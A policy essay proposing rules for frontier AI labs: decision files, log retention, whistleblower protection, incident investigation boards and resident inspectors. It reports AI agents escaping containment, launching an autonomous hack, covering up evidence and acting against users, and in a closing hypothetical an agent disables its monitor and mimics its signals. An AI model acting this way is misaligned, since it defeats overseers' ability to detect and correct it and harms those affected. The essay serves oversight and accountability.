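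The definition depends so heavily on injury that it excludes most near misses. A similar rule in aviation would not have covered the United crew's narrow escape before the TWA crash. OpenAI's warning signs in May and June also involved no injuries. KQED points out that only OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly disclosed models escaping containment, and that nobody in government can say how often it happens elsewhere.

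New York's faster deadline would not have helped, because the RAISE Act uses almost the same definition word for word. The EU's rules fit better, since the Code calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach and sets no minimum number of deaths. But the EU AI Act's definition excludes models that a company uses only for research before release, and most of the agents involved ran on such a model. Some ran on a model that OpenAI sells, so relying on that exception would have been risky for the company.

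The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told KQED that the law was still strong. By September he was calling its failure to cover the attack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It reportedly wants developers to be required to monitor models in training for signs that the models could break into other companies' systems. That would help prevent another attack but wouldn't by itself require anyone to report one.

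### What a stock market listing adds

OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidential drafts for a stock market listing in June 2026, at valuations of nearly $1 trillion each, according to Harvey (2026), *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. By late September, Anthropic had a prospectus, which describes a company to potential investors. In mid-November, The Next Web still described Anthropic's listing as upcoming.

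The Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies to a company in stages as it goes public. A confidential draft registration statement doesn't trigger the Act, but publicly filing the statement makes the company an "issuer", and some rules then apply. For example, its auditors must keep their working papers for seven years under SEC rules. Once its shares are listed, the company must have a channel for accounting complaints, and the Act protects staff who report suspected fraud against shareholders from retaliation.

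The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each quarterly and annual report, starting with the first. They also certify that the company has procedures to ensure important information reaches them. From the second annual report, management must assess the company's controls over its accounts, and at companies this large an outside auditor must also examine those controls.

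The Dodd-Frank Act's coverage changes less at that point, because the SEC's whistleblower awards and its ban on contracts that impede reports to the agency already cover private companies. But a listed company makes many more statements to investors, so there are more that an insider could show to be false.

These duties could help with safety when a company has made a specific claim. Suppose Ines's company says in its prospectus that it monitors every AI agent, but its executives know that one team's monitor has been off for weeks. Investors could sue over the claim, and the SEC could demand the messages that show who knew. The executives' certificates would also make it harder for them to say that nobody had told them.

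But securities law lets a company take many risks as long as it describes them honestly. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said that errors, misalignment or security exploits could have real-world consequences, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Such a warning informs investors and protects the company if something goes wrong, but it doesn't oblige anyone to fix a faulty monitor.

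Securities law also focuses mainly on information that would matter to a reasonable investor. If Leila's dosing fault led to $20 million in settlements, that would be 0.002% of the value of a $1 trillion company. The SEC doesn't judge importance by size alone, and 20 deaths might damage the company's reputation enough to matter to investors. But whether the company had to report the fault would still depend on its effect on the shares. Auditors examine internal controls over financial reporting, and could approve all of them without opening an agent transcript.

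### What state subpoenas can reach

State attorneys general can demand documents without an AI law, because they can usually investigate under consumer protection statutes, which have no 50-death threshold. On 12 June 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, served a subpoena on OpenAI for a coalition of 42 states. According to Harvey, the subpoena covered records on advertising, how the company keeps users engaged, consumer and health data, ChatGPT's treatment of children and older people, and "sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI said it was cooperating. The states can seek internal documents on these subjects even though none is a catastrophic risk and SB 53 would never have required OpenAI to submit those documents.

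In August, Alabama's Attorney General, Steve Marshall, opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that his subpoena to OpenAI demanded all documents related to the attack, details of the tests that led to it and of the company's safety measures, information on every employee involved in training the model, and the names of anyone who had raised concerns beforehand. OpenAI had until 14 September to comply.

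Alabama's demand covers subjects that OpenAI had kept out of METR's review. Relevant messages seem to exist. According to Duball, *The New York Times* reported in September, citing company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff security concerns months before the attack and that executives had pressed for faster testing.

The demand for the names of employees who raised warnings is useful because they could explain what the documents leave out. But to answer it, the company has to list the people who warned it, some of whom may have told only one trusted colleague, and this puts them at risk. An attorney general can reduce that risk by asking for the warnings first and privately interviewing the employees who wrote them.

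A subpoena comes after the fact, so it can obtain only what the company still has, and the company can challenge its scope in court. The people suing OpenAI over the attack face the same limits when they request documents. They are suing under a California computer crime statute because only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or founders of several AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to adopt "robust internal controls" and to work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they worked. A committee of each company's board would review the auditors' reports. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*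 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the accord said it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it.

The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditor has no deadline for finishing its work.

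An informal body can respond to events that the statutes don't cover. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. That would not plausibly count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The accord also brings in outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them, and it covers Nvidia, which is better known for its chips than its models.

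How much the auditors learn will depend on the contracts they sign this month. The Illinois law entitles an auditor to the materials the job requires, but none of the December deadlines covers access to transcripts, staff interviews or how long the company must keep what the auditor examined. METR's restricted remit at OpenAI shows how much such terms matter. Under the accord, an auditor who finds out why staff let a dangerous test continue would report it to a committee of the company's board. A state agency would probably need a subpoena to read that report.

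## Which further rules frontier labs need

An auditor hired under the White House accord can examine only the records the company has kept, and will miss a great deal if staff are afraid to talk. Current laws only weakly ensure that companies keep records and that staff can talk safely. Other industries have tried most of the remedies, and some are in bills before Congress.

### A file for each major decision

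OpenAI has not explained publicly why its staff let the ExploitGym test continue after the alert of 27 June, and no American law required anyone to record the reasons. Developers should have to complete a decision file, like the release file modelled on drug manufacturing, before they start a large training run, let staff begin using a new model, or release a model. Anyone who dissented would receive a written answer in the file. Developers would also have to add an entry when they give a model an important new permission, such as internet access, because a model can become more dangerous without any retraining.

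The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has handled dissent among its own staff in this way since 1980. An employee who disagrees with a decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel that took no part in the decision then reviews the opinion, and the employee receives a written answer. An AI company would need little staff time for this. If it made 40 such decisions a year and each file took 50 hours, the work would occupy about one full-time employee.

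If this rule fails, it will most likely be because staff write for a future investigator. An approver will write "risks reviewed and judged acceptable", and an engineer will hesitate to sign a dissent that may be read out in court. Requiring specific entries, such as a list of failed tests, leaves less room for vague answers. The law could also provide that a recorded dissent doesn't by itself prove negligence, since a company with no recorded disagreement has probably discouraged it. Some explanations will still be empty, but the record will give an investigator a name, a time and a list of failed tests to work from.

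### Keeping the evidence

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read American officials' email. Microsoft could not prove how they had obtained the key, because it had deleted the relevant logs under its retention policy. A frontier developer could easily lose evidence of a breach in the same way.

A reasonable minimum would be to keep transcripts of agents working inside the company for one year, and evaluation data and anything connected with a serious alert for five years. Labs should keep decision files for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward, the period New York adopted in 2025 and then dropped. The rule would not cover customers' conversations unless a monitor had flagged them.

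Storing agents' transcripts costs little compared with running the agents. Suppose a company's internal agents produce a trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. At about four bytes each, that comes to 1.46 million gigabytes a year. At $0.02 per gigabyte a month, a full year's transcripts would cost about $350,000 a year to store. Producing them would cost $365 million even at a dollar per million tokens. Including screenshots would multiply the storage bill several times, but it would still be a small fraction of the total cost.

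A minimum retention period doesn't help if an investigation outlasts it, so deletion should also stop automatically after certain events. These could include an agent disabling its monitor, leaving its test environment, using someone else's password or altering a log. Software would then suspend deletion of that system's records and the responsible staff's chat channels, without waiting for a lawyer. Aircraft operators already have to preserve wreckage, recordings and documents after an accident until the NTSB takes charge of them. The loss of the cockpit audio from the Alaska Airlines flight shows why the AI rule should not depend on someone remembering to act.

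Companies would object that agents set off alarms so often that everything would soon be on hold. To keep the number of holds manageable, someone outside the team could lift a hold after 30 days by recording a reason.

Finally, the company should not be able to alter every copy of its records. American brokers have faced a similar requirement since 1997. At first they had to store electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite, but more recently they have been allowed to keep a full audit trail instead. The need is greater in AI because the agents themselves may alter the records. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, since models have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

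An independent custodian could hold an encrypted copy of the most important logs while a government agency held the key. The copy would give thieves another target, but they would also have to steal the key from the agency to read it. For the most sensitive material, the custodian could hold only cryptographic fingerprints of the logs.

### Safety findings and privilege

OpenAI's board received the results of its inquiry into Altman's dismissal orally, and Meta's researchers say lawyers advised them to run sensitive studies under legal privilege. An AI company could likewise report a dangerous test result orally or run the test under privilege.

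A narrow rule would prevent this by requiring the company to write a factual report within 30 days of a serious incident. The report would cover what happened, what the tests found, who knew and what has changed, and the company could not withhold it as privileged. The company's legal advice about liability would stay confidential. Chemical plants have had a comparable rule since 1992. They must begin investigating within 48 hours of any incident that caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have caused one, write a report on the contributing factors, and keep it for five years. That rule covers near misses, which SB 53 mostly leaves out.

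Since most companies investigate serious incidents anyway, the extra cost is modest. Lawyers' interviews with employees could remain privileged, which would answer the lawyers' objection that employees will stop speaking frankly to them. Courts also already separate facts from advice. In 2020 a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, partly because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons. The weakness is that the company's own lawyers would decide what counts as fact and what counts as advice, so a judge would sometimes have to read the disputed pages in private.

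### Whom and what to protect

California gives little protection to Tomás, the contractor whose worst results disappeared from a published report, or to Leila, who found a lawful but deadly dosing fault. Gitau and colleagues would extend the federal bill to outside testers and let them go straight to a federal court if the Labor Department's procedure doesn't fit their case. The same proposal would count any company that can influence a tester's work through a contract as an employer.

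They have a good precedent in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints under the act, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000, many because the person worked for a subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that it also protects contractors' employees. Correcting the definition at the start would have almost no drawbacks. The risk that developers would invite fewer evaluators is much smaller where the law requires an audit, as Illinois law will from 2028.

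Employees like Leila need protection when they report a "substantial and specific danger", even if no one has broken a law. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a hypothetical model that, after a little jailbreaking, gives excellent advice on terrorist attacks with conventional explosives. The paper was written before SB 53 passed, but the Act's list still leaves out attacks that people carry out with conventional explosives. Illinois already protects employees in every industry who report such a danger in good faith.

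LawAI also makes the best argument against protecting every disclosure about a frontier model, which is that a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its engineers and calling her a whistleblower. LawAI would protect only reports to a designated government office that can keep them secure. This limit is sensible if the office exists and replies. Ganz and Koch advise against protecting public disclosure in the United States because it would be unprecedented, yet both worked on the amendments that propose it. A secure office with short deadlines should come before protection for public disclosure, since it would leave fewer people with a reason to go public.

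Whistleblower laws for frontier labs need a clause that explicitly covers safety staff, because a company can argue that a researcher who reported a fault was just doing her job, not blowing the whistle. California's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report problems as part of their job, and in 1984 a federal appeals court protected a nuclear quality inspector who had raised problems internally. Protection in other states is less consistent. To avoid making safety researchers impossible to fire, lawmakers could protect their routine warnings but apply the 90-day presumption of retaliation only to reports they take beyond their own managers.

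Lawmakers should also forbid contracts that silence whistleblowers, not just make them unenforceable. Ganz and Koch would also ban forcing whistleblowers into private arbitration and require companies to notify staff of their rights every year. Companies would have to rewrite their contracts once. They could still use confidentiality agreements to protect trade secrets, as long as each agreement clearly exempted protected reports.

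### Rules for talking to evaluators

The October dismissals at OpenAI exposed a gap that is easy to fill. According to Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Mikita Balesni says OpenAI told him it "no longer trusts me because I was speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. OpenAI says he and his colleagues broke clear policies. (Koch founded AIWI, so he is an advocate in this dispute.)

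Before an evaluation begins, the company should give the evaluator and every employee involved a short written protocol, and send the regulator a copy. The protocol would list the permitted subjects and the material staff must remove, and name someone who will answer questions within a day. Companies that join an NTSB investigation sign a similar agreement. Drafting the protocol would take a few days of legal work.

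A company could write the protocol so narrowly that staff could say almost nothing. The law should therefore guarantee employees the right to answer an evaluator's questions truthfully within the agreed scope, and to tell the evaluator when something important lies outside it. Grace, who knew that her company's account of an incident left out earlier warnings, could then have told the evaluator this without handing over any documents.

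### Penalties and rewards

California's $10,000 penalty for retaliation is trivial for a frontier developer. Gitau and colleagues compare a $600,000 payout with the $6 billion a year that such a company may spend on stock compensation. They propose a fine of up to 1% of revenue, which has a precedent in European law and would be harder to ignore. Ganz and Koch would ideally give the money to the person harmed. A fine that large could be excessive for one manager who retaliates out of spite, so regulators should reserve the top of the range for retaliation that senior executives ordered or tolerated.

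Gitau and colleagues propose criminal penalties of up to a year in prison for deliberate retaliation and up to five years in aggravated cases, which include any retaliation against someone who reported a substantial danger to the public. Most AI safety reports would fit that description, so the five-year maximum would usually apply. It would be better to reserve it for threats and violence.

Revenue-based fines would also make rewards worth offering. If a company with revenue of $5 billion were fined 1% of it for hiding a dangerous fault, a 30% award would be $15 million. For an engineer with a 5% chance of receiving it, the award would be worth $750,000 on average, slightly more than the $711,000 Ines stood to lose on average. With SB 53's maximum fine, the same calculation gives $15,000. California's Attorney General would first need the staff to screen out hopeless claims. Protecting employees'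 shares is more urgent than offering rewards. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting a wronged employee's unvested shares vest early, which would help even when the government collects no fine.

### A board that investigates incidents

After the Hugging Face attack, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Such a letter cannot compel an answer. METR obtained much more information, but on terms that OpenAI set.

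According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already said that a proper investigation would need to let investigators run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They would try to find out whether particular training runs had rewarded the misconduct and whether the planned fix would remove the cause. In the hardest cases, the company might retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

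Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of LawAI have called for a federal body that could do this work. Under their proposal, as described in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), an investigation would begin only after a clear trigger and cover only the incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that companies don't face several inquiries at once. In November, members of both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026).

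An investigation should not depend on anyone having died. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) identifies a gap in the response to serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If a board had investigated all of them, with three people spending two months on each, it would have needed 22 investigators for a year. At $500,000 each, including support, they would have cost $11 million. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Finding 22 people with the right skills and no stake in the companies would be harder.

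The NTSB works quickly with companies partly because it doesn't punish them. It establishes the facts, decides the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or suspend a licence. The FAA and prosecutors handle penalties separately. Manufacturers and airlines lend their experts to the investigation, but lawyers and insurers can't take part. Nobody may use the Board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though its investigators' factual findings are generally available. When Boeing discussed the door-plug investigation with journalists in 2024, the NTSB cut off the company's access to the information it was gathering.

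This separation suits part of the problem in AI. Like the immunity for pilots who report to NASA, it would encourage engineers to explain their mistakes, which matters because investigators need the developer's experts to understand its systems. But an AI company may be the only one that knows about an incident, whereas an air crash is hard to hide. The cause may also be a deliberate decision to accept a risk, in which case a report that doesn't address responsibility would omit the main finding.

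An AI board should therefore protect people who answer truthfully and prevent its conclusions from being used in damages claims, but let regulators and prosecutors obtain the original logs and messages. It should not protect anyone who lied or destroyed evidence. The board would also need to be independent of the government of the day. In January 2025, the administration dismissed the members of an earlier federal body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies. That board also had no subpoena power.

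### Inspectors inside companies

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer want officials in place before something goes wrong, whereas a board arrives afterward. Their SAFE AI Act would require incident reports, impose civil penalties and let states set stricter rules, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before staff or customers use them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

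Nuclear power stations have had resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission since the late 1970s. They can walk into a control room unannounced and hear what staff are worried about. But inspectors were stationed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while acid ate a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Workers discovered the hole in 2002. Inspectors can also grow too close to the people they watch, as the New York Fed's own review found among its bank examiners. Rotating inspectors regularly helps, and so does having a second team check the first team's work. Placing ten evaluators at each of six AI companies would cost $30 million a year, at $500,000 per evaluator, which the companies could pay through fees, as nuclear operators do.

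Anthropic prefers private evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the company's draft bill, which would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Arthur Andersen's situation at Enron shows why that safeguard is weak, since an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to please it whatever the terms of the contract. It would be safer for the agency to choose the evaluator and charge the company. The draft's thresholds for deaths and damage match SB 53's, so they would also have excluded the Hugging Face attack.

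Both arrangements have a technical problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal rules, points out that severe-risk evaluations and outside audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. This is a strong reason not to treat an inspector's approval as proof that a model is safe, but a weaker reason to wait, because an inspector needs no new methods to check whether a monitor was running or whether the company deleted a failed test.

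### Leaks, paperwork and companies that move

Every outsider who sees a model's secrets might leak them, and redaction is becoming less reliable. In its inquiry into the crash of UPS Flight 2976, the NTSB withheld the cockpit recording but published spectrograms, which are images of the sound. People used AI to turn the images back into audio, and the NTSB suspended public access to its investigation files, according to the OECD's *AI Reconstructs and Leaks Protected Cockpit Audio from UPS Crash* (2026). Attackers also target evaluators such as METR, which disclosed that they had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

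An AI board should therefore publish its findings but keep the raw material on secure computers, and model weights should never leave the developer. Instructions for making a weapon need even tighter control, and most investigators could work from a description of the test and its score instead. These precautions can't remove the risk, and they are a good reason to have one well-protected federal office rather than a separate archive in every state.

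Paperwork endangers safety when it takes time from the people who would otherwise fix the monitor. If a company has 50 safety researchers and each spends four hours a week on compliance, it loses the equivalent of five full-time researchers. Computers can fill in most entries in a decision file, and regulators in California, New York, Illinois and the EU could all accept the same incident form. Lawmakers should also require a review after three years and drop any entry that no inspector has used.

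Developers may threaten to move to avoid further rules. Moving from California to Texas would take a company's staff and files outside some state rules, which is one of LawAI's reasons for preferring a federal whistleblower law. Moving abroad would help less, because a country can attach duties to the sale of a model, as the EU does, wherever it was trained. The threat is more credible for models used internally, since a company could run its most dangerous experiments in a country with no inspectors. A US federal law could still cover some of these experiments by applying to any company that sells in the United States or uses American data centres. A power to block releases might give a company enough reason to move a laboratory, but record-keeping on the scale described here costs too little to do so.

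### One incident under two sets of rules

Suppose Ines's company deletes agent transcripts after 30 days and chat messages after 90. The agent corrupts a customer's database on the night it stops its monitor, but nobody is hurt. The state agency asks about the monitoring four months later, when the transcripts and messages from that night have been deleted. The proposed rules in the table cover the decision files, the investigation board and the inspectors.

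| Stage | Current rules | Proposed rules | Does the outcome change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday night | The agent stops the monitor and damages the database | The same | No |
| Tuesday | Ordinary deletion continues | Software suspends deletion and copies the logs to a custodian | Yes |
| Ines's internal report | Her first update may come after the release | The investigation board and the resident inspector can also hear from her | Probably |
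| Release | The approver may never see her warning | The approver must answer it in writing, and Commerce can block the release | Perhaps |
| Ines's dismissal | She has a claim if she reasonably suspected a breach of law | She also has a claim if the danger was lawful, and the fine is larger | Her chances improve, but a lawsuit may still take years |
| The agency's question | The company says no, and the transcript and messages are gone | The agency obtains both | Yes |
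| The agent's motive | Unknown | Investigators can rerun the model, but may not be able to read its reasoning | Perhaps |

The proposed rules would most change what the agency can prove. It would have the transcript, the chat messages and the approver's written answer, whereas under current rules it has only Ines's memory against her manager's, unless she kept a copy. A false reply to the agency's question would also be far riskier for the company.

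If oversight depends on five steps that each succeed 80% of the time (an invented figure), it works in about 33% of cases. If the new rules raised the success rate of the first three steps (recording the event, keeping the record and having someone report it) to 95%, oversight would work in about 55% of cases (0.95³ × 0.8² ≈ 0.55). For a much higher rate, the agency would also need both staff who can understand the evidence and the power to act on it.

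Some versions of the incident would end the same way under both sets of rules. The agent might imitate the monitor's normal signals so well that no software suspended deletion and Ines noticed nothing. Or the approver might read her warning, honestly explain in writing why he thought the risk acceptable, and release the model. If Commerce agreed with him and they were both wrong, the records would help investigators reconstruct the mistake but would not have kept the model from reaching customers.
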